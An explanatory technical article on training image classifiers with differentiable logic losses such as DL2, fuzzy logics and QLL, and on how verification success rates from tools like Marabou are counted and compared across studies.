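# Does training with differentiable logic losses make neural networks easier to verify?

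## Logic losses, neural network verifiers and the question between them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels on a set of examples. Matching those labels does not guarantee correct predictions on nearly identical inputs. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small to notice could alter the predicted class of an image, even in very accurate networks.

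*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes two lines of research that still run largely in parallel. Machine-learning researchers looked for ways to train networks to behave well around their data. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, built tools that prove or refute a stated property of a finished network. Differentiable logics bring the logical language of verification into training. A differentiable logic is a rule that translates a logical formula into a real-valued function, which can then serve as an extra penalty during training. The hope is that networks trained with this penalty will pass verification more often.

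### What a specification is

A specification, or property, is a logical statement that a network's outputs must satisfy for every input in a stated region. The example that recurs most concerns a single image $\hat x$ whose true class is $c$. It requires the true class to keep the highest score however the image changes within a small range:

$$\text{for all } x \in B_\varepsilon(\hat x) \text{ and all classes } i:\quad f(x)_c \ge f(x)_i$$

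Here $f(x)_i$ is the score of class $i$, and $B_\varepsilon(\hat x)$ is the set of images in which no pixel differs from $\hat x$ by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation radius. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the region is a cube in 784 dimensions. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each pixel can independently get lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range. Testing cannot check every image in such a region, because the cube's corners alone number $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$.

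The word "robustness" covers several properties, so it is useful to check which one an experiment used. The formula above defines classification robustness. Standard robustness requires that the outputs move by at most $\delta$ when the input moves by at most $\varepsilon$. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) warn in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that training for one kind of robustness may not produce another. "Strong classification robustness" requires only that the true class's score stay above a fixed threshold. Despite its name, it is weaker than classification robustness, because another class may still score higher.

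Robustness is a special case of a more general kind of property, in which a condition on the input implies a condition on the output. Engineers who designed an aircraft collision-avoidance system wrote such properties for its network, such as that it must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The output condition can contain "and", "or" and "not". For example, a rule that forbids one of five manoeuvres requires the network to choose the first, second, third or fourth of the others, and no ordinary classification loss expresses that "or" directly.

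Networks seldom learn such properties from data, because the training set has no labels for most of the points that the specification covers. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) call this failure the biggest obstacle to verification, ahead of the amount of computation required, because a verifier cannot prove a property that the network does not have.

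### The training objective

Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey, separate methods that put a constraint into the loss from methods that build it into the network's structure. Differentiable logics are of the loss-based kind, so they work with any architecture, but they only encourage the property. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, write the objective as

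$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,\hat y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\hat y, f_\theta(\hat x)) \;+\; \lambda \sup_{x\in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)} [\![\phi]\!](\hat y, f_\theta(x))\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and the expectation is an average over labelled examples. The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ measures the error on the example itself. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. The logic loss $[\![\phi]\!]$ is the number that the differentiable logic produces from the specification $\phi$, evaluated at the worst input in the region. With $\lambda = 0$ only the prediction loss remains, which is plain training. Adversarial training, an older method, uses no formula $\phi$ and minimises the prediction loss at the worst input that an attack can find.

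The weight $\lambda$ is hard to set. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, tried values from 0.2 to 6 and found that constraint satisfaction did not rise or fall steadily with $\lambda$. For the 2026 experiments, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during training so that the weighted logic term's gradient was half as long as the prediction term's. This prevents a logic from doing better or worse in a comparison merely because its loss values are large.

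Nobody can compute the supremum quickly, because a network's score over a 784-dimensional cube has many local maxima, and finding the highest is about as hard as verification itself. Training programs therefore approximate it with a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. The attack starts from a point in the cube and computes how the logic loss changes with each pixel. It moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, clips any pixel that has left the cube back to its boundary, and repeats. The training step then changes the weights to lower the loss at the point found. In the 2026 experiments on digits and clothing, the attack took 20 steps from each of two starting points. Plain PGD's results depend heavily on its settings, so Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used AutoPGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size.

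The attack also handles "for all", which one might expect the logic to do. DL2, the best-known differentiable logic, has no quantifier in its language. As Ślusarz and colleagues point out, its designers handled "for every $x$ in the region" outside the formula, by taking the worst perturbation that PGD found. The rules that follow translate only what must hold at one input.

### The rules of seven logics

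Fischer and colleagues designed DL2 ("Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics") for neural networks in 2019. Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager are fuzzy logics, which are older than DL2 and treat truth as a degree between 0 and 1. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how systems behave over time. Varnai and Dimarogonas introduced the smooth STL connectives used here in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020) to give a learning robot a better reward signal. The 2026 paper proposes Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). In the comparison column below, $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers compared; in the last two columns, they are the values of the two sub-formulas.

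| Logic | Range, and what counts as true | $a \le b$ | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ or $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | $[0,\infty]$; exactly 0 | $\max(a-b,\,0)$ | $a+b$ | $a\cdot b$ |
| Gödel | $[0,1]$; 1 | 1 if $a\le b$, otherwise $b$ | $\min(a,b)$ | $\max(a,b)$ |
| Łukasiewicz | $[0,1]$; 1 | $\min(1-a+b,\,1)$ | $\max(a+b-1,\,0)$ | $\min(a+b,\,1)$ |
| Product | $[0,1]$; 1 | 1 if $a\le b$, otherwise $b/a$ | $a\cdot b$ | $a+b-ab$ |
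| Yager ($r\ge 1$) | $[0,1]$; 1 | 1 if $a\le b$, otherwise $1-\big((1-b)^r-(1-a)^r\big)^{1/r}$ | $\max\big(1-((1-a)^r+(1-b)^r)^{1/r},\,0\big)$ | $\min\big((a^r+b^r)^{1/r},\,1\big)$ |
| STL ($\nu>0$) | $[-\infty,\infty]$; 0 or more | $b-a$ | $A(a,b)=\dfrac{m e^{(1+\nu)\tilde a}+m e^{(1+\nu)\tilde b}}{e^{\nu\tilde a}+e^{\nu\tilde b}}$ if $m<0$; $\dfrac{a e^{-\nu\tilde a}+b e^{-\nu\tilde b}}{e^{-\nu\tilde a}+e^{-\nu\tilde b}}$ if $m>0$; 0 if $m=0$ | $-A(-a,-b)$ |
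| QLL (hardness $p>0$) | $[-\infty,\infty]$; 0 or less | $a-b$ | $\frac1p\log(e^{pa}+e^{pb})$ | $-\frac1p\log(e^{-pa}+e^{-pb})$ |

In the STL row, $m=\min(a,b)$, $\tilde a=(a-m)/m$ and $\tilde b=(b-m)/m$. Like fuzzy values, STL values increase with satisfaction, so a training program has to reverse their direction before minimising them.

Fuzzy logics have no comparison of their own, so the fuzzy entries in the comparison column are each logic's implication, which equals 1 exactly when $a \le b$ and can stand in for a comparison of two degrees of truth. In *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) assume that something outside the logic assigns a degree of truth to each basic statement. For raw scores, Ślusarz and colleagues gave Gödel logic a different rule, $1-\max(\tanh(a-b),0)$. Results reported for "Gödel" in two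 papers may therefore come from training with different losses.

DL2 translates "and" as a sum, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only when every term is zero, and "or" as a product, because one zero factor makes a product zero. The two are easy to swap, and Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues print them the other way round in one table of their 2025 framework paper. DL2 has no "not". Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan explain that one instead pushes the negation inward until it flips a comparison, so "not $x \le y$" becomes $y < x$, and that "if $x$ then $y$" becomes "not $x$, or $y$".

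For example, suppose the true class $c$ has score 2, and classes 1 and 2 have scores 1 and 2.5. The specification requires $c$ to score at least as high as class 1 and at least as high as class 2. The first comparison holds by 1, and the second fails by 0.5. DL2 gives $0 + 0.5 = 0.5$. QLL uses the signed differences, −1 and 0.5, and combines them into $\log(e^{-1}+e^{0.5}) = 0.70$ at $p=1$ and 0.50 at $p=5$. If class 2 instead scores 1.5, the specification holds. DL2 then gives 0, as it would for any larger margin, so the attack has no gradient to follow. QLL gives −0.03 at $p=1$ and −0.48 at $p=5$. STL with $\nu=1$ and the sign reversed gives 0.48 in the first case and −0.63 in the second.

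Fuzzy logics need inputs between 0 and 1, so the scores must first be converted, usually into probabilities with softmax. With that conversion, the violated case has a truth value of 0.33 in Gödel logic, 0.51 in Yager's with $r=2$, 0.61 in product logic and 0.78 in Łukasiewicz's. All four logics give 1 when the property holds. The same violation can therefore look severe or mild depending on the logic, even before training.

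The sign of a QLL value does not always match the truth of the statement. QLL's "and" always lies between the larger of the two values and that value plus $(\log 2)/p$. A conjunction of 0 or less therefore implies that both parts hold at that input, but both parts can also hold when the conjunction is positive: two comparisons that each hold by 0.5 combine to +0.19 at $p=1$. The "or" errs in the opposite direction. Two parts that each fail by 0.5 combine to −0.19, so a false statement gets a value on the "true" side. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues prove that sign and truth agree only in the limit of infinite $p$, where the connectives become plain maximum and minimum.

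Minimum and maximum are exact, but more complicated connectives can give more useful gradients. The minimum of several values depends only on the smallest, so improving any other part of a conjunction does not raise its value. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem and ask for a conjunction that rises whenever any part rises. Such a conjunction cannot also keep two rules of ordinary logic, that "A and A" has the same value as "A" and that brackets do not matter. Under those rules, {1, 1, 1.1} and {1, 1.1, 1.1} both reduce to {1, 1.1} and get the same value, although the second should score higher because it has two improved parts. Every logic in the table therefore gives up at least one of these three properties. STL drops the freedom to move brackets, so its conjunction must take all its parts at once, and DL2 and QLL drop the equality of "A and A" with "A".

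For classification robustness the QLL loss turns out to be an old acquaintance. The 2026 formula runs the conjunction over all classes, the true one included, which gives

$$\tfrac1p\log\sum_i e^{p\,(f(x)_i-f(x)_c)}$$

At $p=1$ this is the cross-entropy loss. At $p=5$ it is one fifth of the cross-entropy computed on scores multiplied by five. So for this specification, training with QLL is adversarial training with rescaled scores, plus the prediction loss on the clean image. Any resulting gain over plain training might have nothing to do with the logic. Specifications with a different form, such as "every item of clothing scores above every item of footwear when the picture shows clothing", do not reduce to the standard loss in this way.

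### How a verifier reaches a proof

A verifier takes the trained network and the specification and searches the input region for a counterexample, an input at which the output condition fails. It either finds one or concludes that none exists. For classification robustness with ten classes, this means nine searches, one for each incorrect class that might score higher than the true class.

Verification is difficult because of the network's non-linear units, most often ReLUs. A ReLU computes $\max(0,z)$, so it passes a positive input through unchanged ("on") and outputs zero otherwise ("off"). If every unit's state were fixed, the network would be a linear function on the region, and a linear program, a standard and fast optimisation method, could settle the question. Many units do stay in one state across a small region, but unstable ReLUs can be either on or off within it. With $k$ unstable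 ReLUs, there are up to $2^k$ combinations of states.

Marabou, the verifier used in most experiments with logic losses, combines linear programming with SMT solving, a family of methods for reasoning by cases about arithmetic conditions. Such a verifier first replaces each unstable ReLU with linear inequalities that allow everything the real unit can do and somewhat more. If this looser problem has no solution that violates the property, the property is proved. If it has one, the verifier checks whether the real network behaves that way. If it does, the solution is a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into one branch with the unit on and one with it off, and repeats the process in each. The property is proved once no branch contains a violation. Given enough time, this procedure always ends in a proof or a counterexample, so the verifier is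 called complete. In practice, a query that runs out of time ends as "unknown".

An incomplete verifier computes bounds on each unit's output over the region, layer by layer and without splitting, then checks whether the bounds on the final scores rule out a violation. It is fast and its proofs are valid, but its bounds are loose, so it can fail to prove a property that is true. α,β-CROWN, another widely used tool, grew out of this method and adds splitting when the bounds are not enough.

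A network with a single input shows the difference. Let $x$ range from −1 to 1, let two hidden units compute $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,-x)$, and let the lead of the true class over its only rival be $1.5-h_1-h_2$. At most one unit is on at any time, so $h_1+h_2$ never exceeds 1, the lead never drops below 0.5, and the property is true. A verifier that keeps a separate interval for each unit can only bound each between 0 and 1. Its lower bound on the lead is therefore $1.5-1-1=-0.5$, which is too low to prove the property. Splitting on $h_1$ fixes this, because the lead is $1.5-x$ for $x\ge 0$ and $1.5+x$ for $x\le 0$, and both are at least 0.5. The split is unnecessary with the tighter bounds $h_1\le(x+1)/2$ and $h_2\le(1-x)/2$, which are linear in $x$ and together give $h_1+h_2\le 1$. In a deep network, such bounds rarely combine to give an exact result, and the slack grows from layer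 to layer.

When a network fails verification, the natural step is to retrain it with the same specification and verify it again. Researchers call this loop continuous verification. It assumes that training and verification use the same property, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that they often do not, and that researchers have trained networks for one version of robustness and verified another. One remedy is a specification language such as Vehicle, which Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used to pass their properties to Marabou. Even then, a second mismatch remains, because verifiers commonly check a converted copy of the network in exact real-number arithmetic, whereas the deployed program rounds.

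### Lower bounds, upper bounds

Write $v^*$ for the largest violation of the property anywhere in the region, with zero or less meaning that the property holds throughout. An attack reports the largest violation that it happened to find, $v_{\text{attack}}$. A bounding verifier reports a number $u$ that the violation cannot exceed:

$$v_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; v^* \;\le\; u$$

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst case $v^*$, but a proof needs an upper bound of zero or less. In the one-input network above, the strongest possible attack reaches $v^*=-0.5$, while the separate intervals give $u=+0.5$. The attack finds no counterexample, but the verifier cannot prove that none exists. On a larger network, an attack could get stuck at a local maximum below zero when $v^*$ is above zero, which is worse because the violation goes unnoticed until a verifier finds the counterexample.

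Training with a logic loss pushes down $v_{\text{attack}}$, so a low loss reflects only the inputs that the attack visited, scored in the soft arithmetic of the chosen logic. It does not prove that the network satisfies the exact specification. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem linking the two, and they would value one because verification takes much more computation than training. Certified training avoids this gap by minimising an upper bound directly, though it has drawbacks of its own.

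A logic loss could still help by making the property true around more data points, which would give a verifier more true cases to prove. It could also make true properties easier to prove, by producing a network with fewer unstable ReLUs or tighter bounds. The training objective guarantees neither effect. Does reducing the violation that an attack finds also lower the bound on the violation that a verifier can prove, and how much accuracy does the network lose?

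## How a verification success rate is counted: the 2025 MNIST experiment

Part of the answer depends on how one counts. In their 2026 paper on QLL, Flinkow and colleagues measure satisfaction in three ways, with definitions from *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* by Casadio and colleagues (2022). Let $\mathcal X$ be the set of test images and $P(x)$ the condition that the network's output must meet at input $x$. The least rigorous measure, constraint accuracy, draws a set $S(\hat x)$ of $n$ random points from the cube around each image and averages how often the condition holds:

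$$\mathrm{CAcc}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{\hat x\in\mathcal X}\frac1n\sum_{x\in S(\hat x)}\mathbb 1[P(x)]$$

Attack-based satisfaction, or constraint security, replaces the random points with the set $A(\hat x)$ of inputs that an attack returns, usually just one. An image counts only if none of them breaks the condition:

$$\mathrm{CSec}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{\hat x\in\mathcal X}\mathbb 1[P(x)\text{ for all }x\in A(\hat x)]$$

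The most rigorous measure covers the whole cube, which takes a proof:

$$\mathrm{CSat}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{\hat x\in\mathcal X}\mathbb 1[P(x)\text{ for all }x\in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)]$$

Random points are a poor test in 784 dimensions. Suppose a score is a sum in which every pixel has the same weight $w$. At the worst corner of the cube, the score drops by $784\,w\varepsilon$. At a random point, the pixels' changes mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total change is about $16\,w\varepsilon$. The worst case is therefore about 48 standard deviations from the mean, and no feasible number of random draws will come near it. Real networks are not linear, but they also show a large gap. In the 2026 experiments, plainly trained MNIST networks gave the right class the highest score at 94% of random points, while an attack found a misclassified point for every image.

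An attack's success depends on the loss it maximizes. On MNIST, DL2-trained networks from the same experiments scored 100% against an attack that used DL2's loss and 63% against one that used QLL's. A proof rules out both kinds of failure.

The formula for CSat treats each image as either true or false, but a verifier with a time limit can return proved, refuted or unknown. How the unknowns are counted can change a result substantially.

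### Three ways of training, 500 images

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained MNIST classifiers without a logic loss, with DL2, and with a fuzzy logic. They describe the experiment in a poster, *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints*, which cites their 2025 journal article of the same title. The property was "strong classification robustness", with a threshold $\delta$ for the true class's output. Training with the two logic losses used $\varepsilon=0.4$ and a PGD search for the worst point. They then used Marabou to try to prove the property for 500 randomly chosen images at $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with 30 seconds per image.

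The experiment compares two ways of scoring a single inequality. For DL2, the loss is $\max(\delta-f(x)_c,\,0)$. The poster does not give the value of $\delta$ or name the fuzzy logic. Because the property has no "and" or "or", the experiment does not test how the logics combine statements, which is where they differ most.

A radius of 0.4 is large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6. At a radius of 0.5, the cubes around all images would contain the same uniform grey picture, and no classifier could give that one picture the label of every digit.

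The table gives the counts from the poster and adds two rates. The first divides the number of proofs by all 500 images. The second, the ceiling, also counts every omitted image as if Marabou had proved it.

| Training | Test accuracy | $\varepsilon$ | Proved | Rate on the poster | Proved out of 500 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.50% | 0.2 | 3 of 444 | 0.68% | 0.6% | 11.8% |
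| Plain | 96.50% | 0.3 | 0 of 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain | 96.50% | 0.4 | 0 of 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 93.07% | 0.2 | 384 of 413 | 92.98% | 76.8% | 94.2% |
| DL2 | 93.07% | 0.3 | 183 of 331 | 55.29% | 36.6% | 70.4% |
| DL2 | 93.07% | 0.4 | 73 of 356 | 20.51% | 14.6% | 43.4% |
| Fuzzy logic | 94.87% | 0.2 | 368 of 397 | 92.70% | 73.6% | 94.2% |
| Fuzzy logic | 94.87% | 0.3 | 157 of 301 | 52.16% | 31.4% | 71.2% |
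| Fuzzy logic | 94.87% | 0.4 | 27 of 293 | 9.22% | 5.4% | 46.8% |

The gain over plain training holds however successes are counted. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the lowest possible figure for a logic loss is 73.6% and the highest possible figure for plain training is 11.8%. The verification table has no row for ordinary adversarial training, so it is unclear whether the logic itself caused the gain. Accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points with DL2 and 1.6 with the fuzzy logic. DL2 nearly doubled the error rate, from 3.5% to 6.9%.

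Flinkow and colleagues conclude that the training yields some formal guarantees but not strong ones. They suggest trying certified training next.

### What the missing images do to the result

DL2's 20.51% success rate at $\varepsilon=0.4$ is 73 images out of 356. The calculation leaves out the other 144 images, and the poster gives no reason for this. Verification probably timed out on them, an inference that the counts support fairly well.

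Dropping misclassified images would remove the same images at every radius, since a network's prediction on the unperturbed image does not depend on $\varepsilon$. But the number missing for DL2 changes with the radius, from 87 to 169 to 144. The plainly trained network misclassifies 3.5% of test images, yet all 500 images remain in its count at 0.3 and 0.4. Timeouts would produce this pattern, because a network that fails badly has many counterexamples and Marabou finds one quickly. Crashes or memory failures could produce a similar pattern, so the poster's numbers are not enough to identify the cause.

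Write $P$ for the number of images proved, $R$ for those refuted and $U$ for those left unknown. If the omitted images are the unknowns, the poster's rate is $P/(P+R)$, and the true share of images that satisfy the property lies somewhere in this range:

$$\frac{P}{P+R+U}\;\le\;\text{true share}\;\le\;\frac{P+U}{P+R+U}$$

The poster's rate always falls inside the range too. It equals the true share only if the property holds as often among the unknown images as among the decided ones, and there is no reason to expect that, since the unknowns are by definition the difficult cases. With a longer time limit, the number of proofs divided by 500 cannot fall, but $P/(P+R)$ can fall if the verifier finds mostly counterexamples in the extra time. A verifier that decided only one of the 500 images, and proved the property for it, would score 100%.

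For DL2 at $\varepsilon=0.4$, the range runs from 14.6% to 43.4%. For the fuzzy logic, with 27 proofs among 293 counted images, it runs from 5.4% to 46.8%, which contains the whole DL2 range. DL2's success rate on the poster is more than twice as high (20.51% against 9.22%), and it did produce more proofs. But Marabou would also have refuted more of its images, 283 against 266. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, both refutation counts are 29. This experiment therefore doesn't show which network satisfies the property more often.

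By contrast, both logic-loss networks reached 100% attack-based satisfaction, and even plain training reached 79.68%. On the same reading of the counts, Marabou refuted all 500 images of the plainly trained network at radii 0.3 and 0.4, and at least 441 at 0.2. The poster does not give the attack's radius, but for any of these three, the counts imply that the attack missed violations on most of the images it passed.

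### A checklist for any reported rate

1. What is the denominator? A percentage without its fraction is hard to interpret. The poster prints both, and without the fractions nobody could have done the recount above.
2. Where did the unknowns go? An author can drop them, count them as failures or list them separately. In 2026 Flinkow and colleagues switched to a separate column, so that a reader can see, for instance, that 46% of images were proved for one QLL setting and another 30% were unknown.
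3. How long did the verifier run, and which verifier was it? In the latest round of the field's annual competition, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. A deliberately simple tool, under the same time limits, settled 1,551. Marabou did not compete that year. An image that it leaves open after 30 seconds might be easy for another program.
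4. Do misclassified images count? For classification robustness they fail at once, because the original image lies inside its own cube. Leaving them out can flatter a network a lot. One TinyImageNet classifier in the competition report has proofs for 27.81% of all test images, which is 67% of the images that it classifies correctly.
5. Do the training radius and the verified radius match? A counterexample in a small cube also lies in every larger cube around the same image, so satisfaction can only fall as the radius grows. The poster's best figures, around 93%, come from networks trained at 0.4 and verified at 0.2.
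6. How many images did the verifier check? With 500 random images the 95% margin of error is at most about 4.4 percentage points either way. With 100 it is nearly 10.
7. How many times did the authors repeat the training? The poster reports one figure per method, without a spread. This may well matter more than the number of images: in the 2026 experiments, the verified share for one setting had a standard deviation of 23 points across five random seeds.
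8. Could a trivial network pass?

The last item applies to the poster's property. If a classifier outputs raw scores, adding the same large constant to all ten of them doesn't change its predictions, test accuracy, softmax probabilities or cross-entropy loss. But it raises the true class's score above the threshold throughout every cube, so a verifier could prove the property for every image even though the network is exactly as easy to fool as before.

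The trick does not work if the outputs are probabilities. In that case, a property with $\delta$ above one half implies classification robustness, because the other nine classes share less than half the probability. The poster's formula could apply to either probabilities or raw scores, while the 2026 paper applies the threshold to raw scores. The poster's networks evidently did not use the trick fully, since Marabou would then have found far fewer violations at 0.4. Even so, a high verified rate for this property is weaker evidence than it looks.

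Other properties also have trivial solutions. A network that ignores its input satisfies standard robustness because its outputs never change. Classification robustness, when written with "at least as high as", holds for a network that gives all ten classes the same score. In these cases the accuracy figure helps reveal the problem, since such networks are right about one time in ten.

### Conventions in certified training and at VNN-COMP

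Researchers who work on certified training have settled most of these choices. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, defines certified accuracy as the share of all samples in the dataset for which a sound verifier proves classification robustness. Misclassified images and timeouts stay in the denominator, so they lower the score. The verifier must also prove that the true class scores strictly higher than every other class, which excludes the network with ten equal scores.

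By this convention, DL2's result at $\varepsilon=0.4$ would be 14.6%. It still would not be comparable with the benchmark's figures, because the benchmark tests a different property, uses radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and allows 1,000 seconds per image.

Besides certified accuracy, Mao and colleagues report natural accuracy, measured on unperturbed images, and adversarial accuracy, the share of images that stay correctly classified under a strong attack. Certified and adversarial accuracy form a range like the one above, with the attack giving the upper end. For certified training, this range can be very narrow; one method on MNIST at 0.3 has 93.95% certified and 94.66% adversarial accuracy.

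Their convention also has a weakness. The benchmark lists certified accuracy as roughly zero for networks from plain adversarial training because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within the time limit. This is weak evidence, since a true rate of 25% would still be possible if those ten were a random draw. "Not certified" here means that the verifier ran out of time. The property may still hold, as adversarial accuracy for the same networks on MNIST is above 93%. Mao and colleagues also complain that papers often copy rivals' published numbers even though the verifier and time limit were different, so some past comparisons reflect differences in the verifier as much as in the training.

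VNN-COMP, by contrast, ranks verifiers. It gives a refutation as many points as a proof, so a high score doesn't measure how often the networks satisfied their specifications. Under the 2026 rules, a tool earns 10 points for either result, gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Each problem has its own time limit, and the limits in one benchmark can total at most six hours. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

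Raw solve rates do not show this either, because the people who propose benchmarks often select the problems. For one set of small vision transformers, the proposers removed every image on which a heavy PGD attack (100 steps, 1,000 restarts) succeeded or which a fast incomplete method could prove, leaving only images that neither method had settled. In a new benchmark built from certifiably trained networks, α,β-CROWN had already timed out after 1,000 seconds on 18 of the 60 problems, although such cases made up only 5% of the 60,000 problems from which the 60 were chosen.

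For that set of 60,000, Ladner and colleagues list the timeouts beside certified accuracy for each network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, at a radius of 2/255, the standard network has 66.0% certified accuracy and 6.6% timeouts. A wider version has 60.3% and 14.3%. Adding the timeouts gives overlapping ranges of 66.0 to 72.6% and 60.3 to 74.6%, so the wider network's lower certified accuracy doesn't show that it is less robust. The order of DL2 and the fuzzy logic was uncertain for the same reason. The uncertainty remained here even though the time limit was more than thirty times as long as the poster's and the verifier was one of the strongest available.

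The competition has also tightened what counts as a refutation. To allow for rounding, earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that lay outside the input region by no more than a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could then both be correct, because one tool could prove the property on the exact region while another found a violation just outside it. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers run the network on it themselves. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

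Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from one highly ranked verifier, and one from the winner, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. They could catch many of these because several tools worked on the same problems. Researchers usually test logic losses with a single verifier, so its proofs don't get this check.

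## The first studies, 2019 to 2025: satisfaction measured by sampling and attack

Fischer and colleagues tested DL2 in 2019 on rules that compare inputs already in the dataset, and on rules that cover the whole cube around an input. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan relay three of the original results for dataset rules. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, a robustness rule held in 94.5% of cases after plain training and 98.36% with DL2. On CIFAR-10, a rule that a car must resemble a truck more than a dog, along with similar rules for other classes, went from 93.67% to 99.68%. The only large gain was for a Lipschitz rule on Fashion-MNIST, which limits how far the outputs can move relative to the distance between two images:

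$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Satisfaction of this rule rose from 5.62% to 99.78%.

None of the three figures covers a region of inputs, so a verifier would have had nothing to prove. Two pictures of clothing usually differ in hundreds of pixels, so a Lipschitz rule between them limits the network's average slope over a long distance, whereas adversarial examples depend on the slope right next to an image. These distances may also explain why the robustness rule started at 94.5%. If the rule applies only to pairs that lie close together, most pairs satisfy it automatically.

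For rules about cubes, Fischer and colleagues measured satisfaction under attack but called it "constraint accuracy", a term later papers use for satisfaction at random points. They also suggested that training with logic losses might reduce ordinary accuracy, as Tsipras and colleagues had reported for adversarial robustness.

### Four definitions of robustness, and a first use of Marabou

In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) compared DL2 losses with older training methods and ran a verifier on some of the networks. They used Fashion-MNIST and ten classes of German traffic signs, converted to 48 × 48 greyscale images. Their main networks had one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs.

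Besides plain training, they tried adversarial training and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Here it added two copies per image, made either with random noise or with a one-step attack. They also trained with DL2 losses for three properties, all at $\varepsilon=0.1$:

- strong classification robustness, with the true class's output above 0.52
- standard robustness, with outputs that move by at most $\delta=10$
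- Lipschitz robustness, with outputs that move at most $L=10$ times as far as the input

They did not train with a logic loss for classification robustness, because that property is usually defined with arg max, which picks the highest-scoring class and has no useful gradient. The 2026 study avoids this problem by comparing the class scores in pairs.

A network that is Lipschitz-robust around an image is also standard-robust there with $\delta=\varepsilon L$, which is 1 at these settings. Standard robustness and classification robustness don't imply each other. If the probability of a 7 drops from 51% to 49%, the output barely moves but the predicted class may change. If it rises from 51% to 91%, the output moves a lot but the class stays the same.

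Casadio and colleagues cut the hidden layer to 30 units to make the networks easier for Marabou to verify. They checked 200 test images per dataset. The table gives verified satisfaction in percent.

| Training | Clothing: classification robustness | Clothing: standard robustness | Signs: classification robustness | Signs: standard robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
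| DL2, strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2, standard | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| DL2, Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

Training with the Lipschitz loss improved standard robustness more than training with the standard robustness loss did. Casadio and colleagues conclude that one should train for a stronger property to verify a weaker one. But the Lipschitz loss also set a tighter limit. It penalises any movement above 1, even at the edge of the cube, while the standard loss penalises only movement above 10, which is also the limit that Marabou checked. The study has no network trained for standard robustness with $\delta=1$, so it does not show whether the kind of property matters or only the tighter limit.

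Standard robustness also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by ten changes no prediction, but it makes a limit of 10 as easy to meet as a limit of 100 was before. Scale does not affect classification robustness, so I would put more weight on the classification robustness columns.

 

On clothing, the Lipschitz loss raised the count from 3 images to 68, and on traffic signs from 1 to 9. The sign network's scores stayed within 10 for 97% of the images, but Marabou proved that the class stayed the same for fewer than 5% of them.

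Marabou did not prove the Lipschitz property for any image on any of the eight networks, including the two trained for it. Casadio and colleagues consider such properties too hard for current verifiers, so the failures may reflect Marabou's limits as well as the networks'. The larger clothing network trained with the Lipschitz loss withstood an attack on the same property, though.

The strong classification loss raised the count by only one image on each dataset, which could easily be chance. Marabou could not process softmax, so these networks produced scores between −100 and 100. On that scale, the loss's threshold of 0.52 does not guarantee the right class, because the true class can score 0.52 while another scores 5.

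One entry is 65.8%, which no whole number of images out of 200 gives, although 131 out of 199 does. At least one image is therefore probably missing from the count. The description of the experiment gives neither a time limit nor a number of unknowns.

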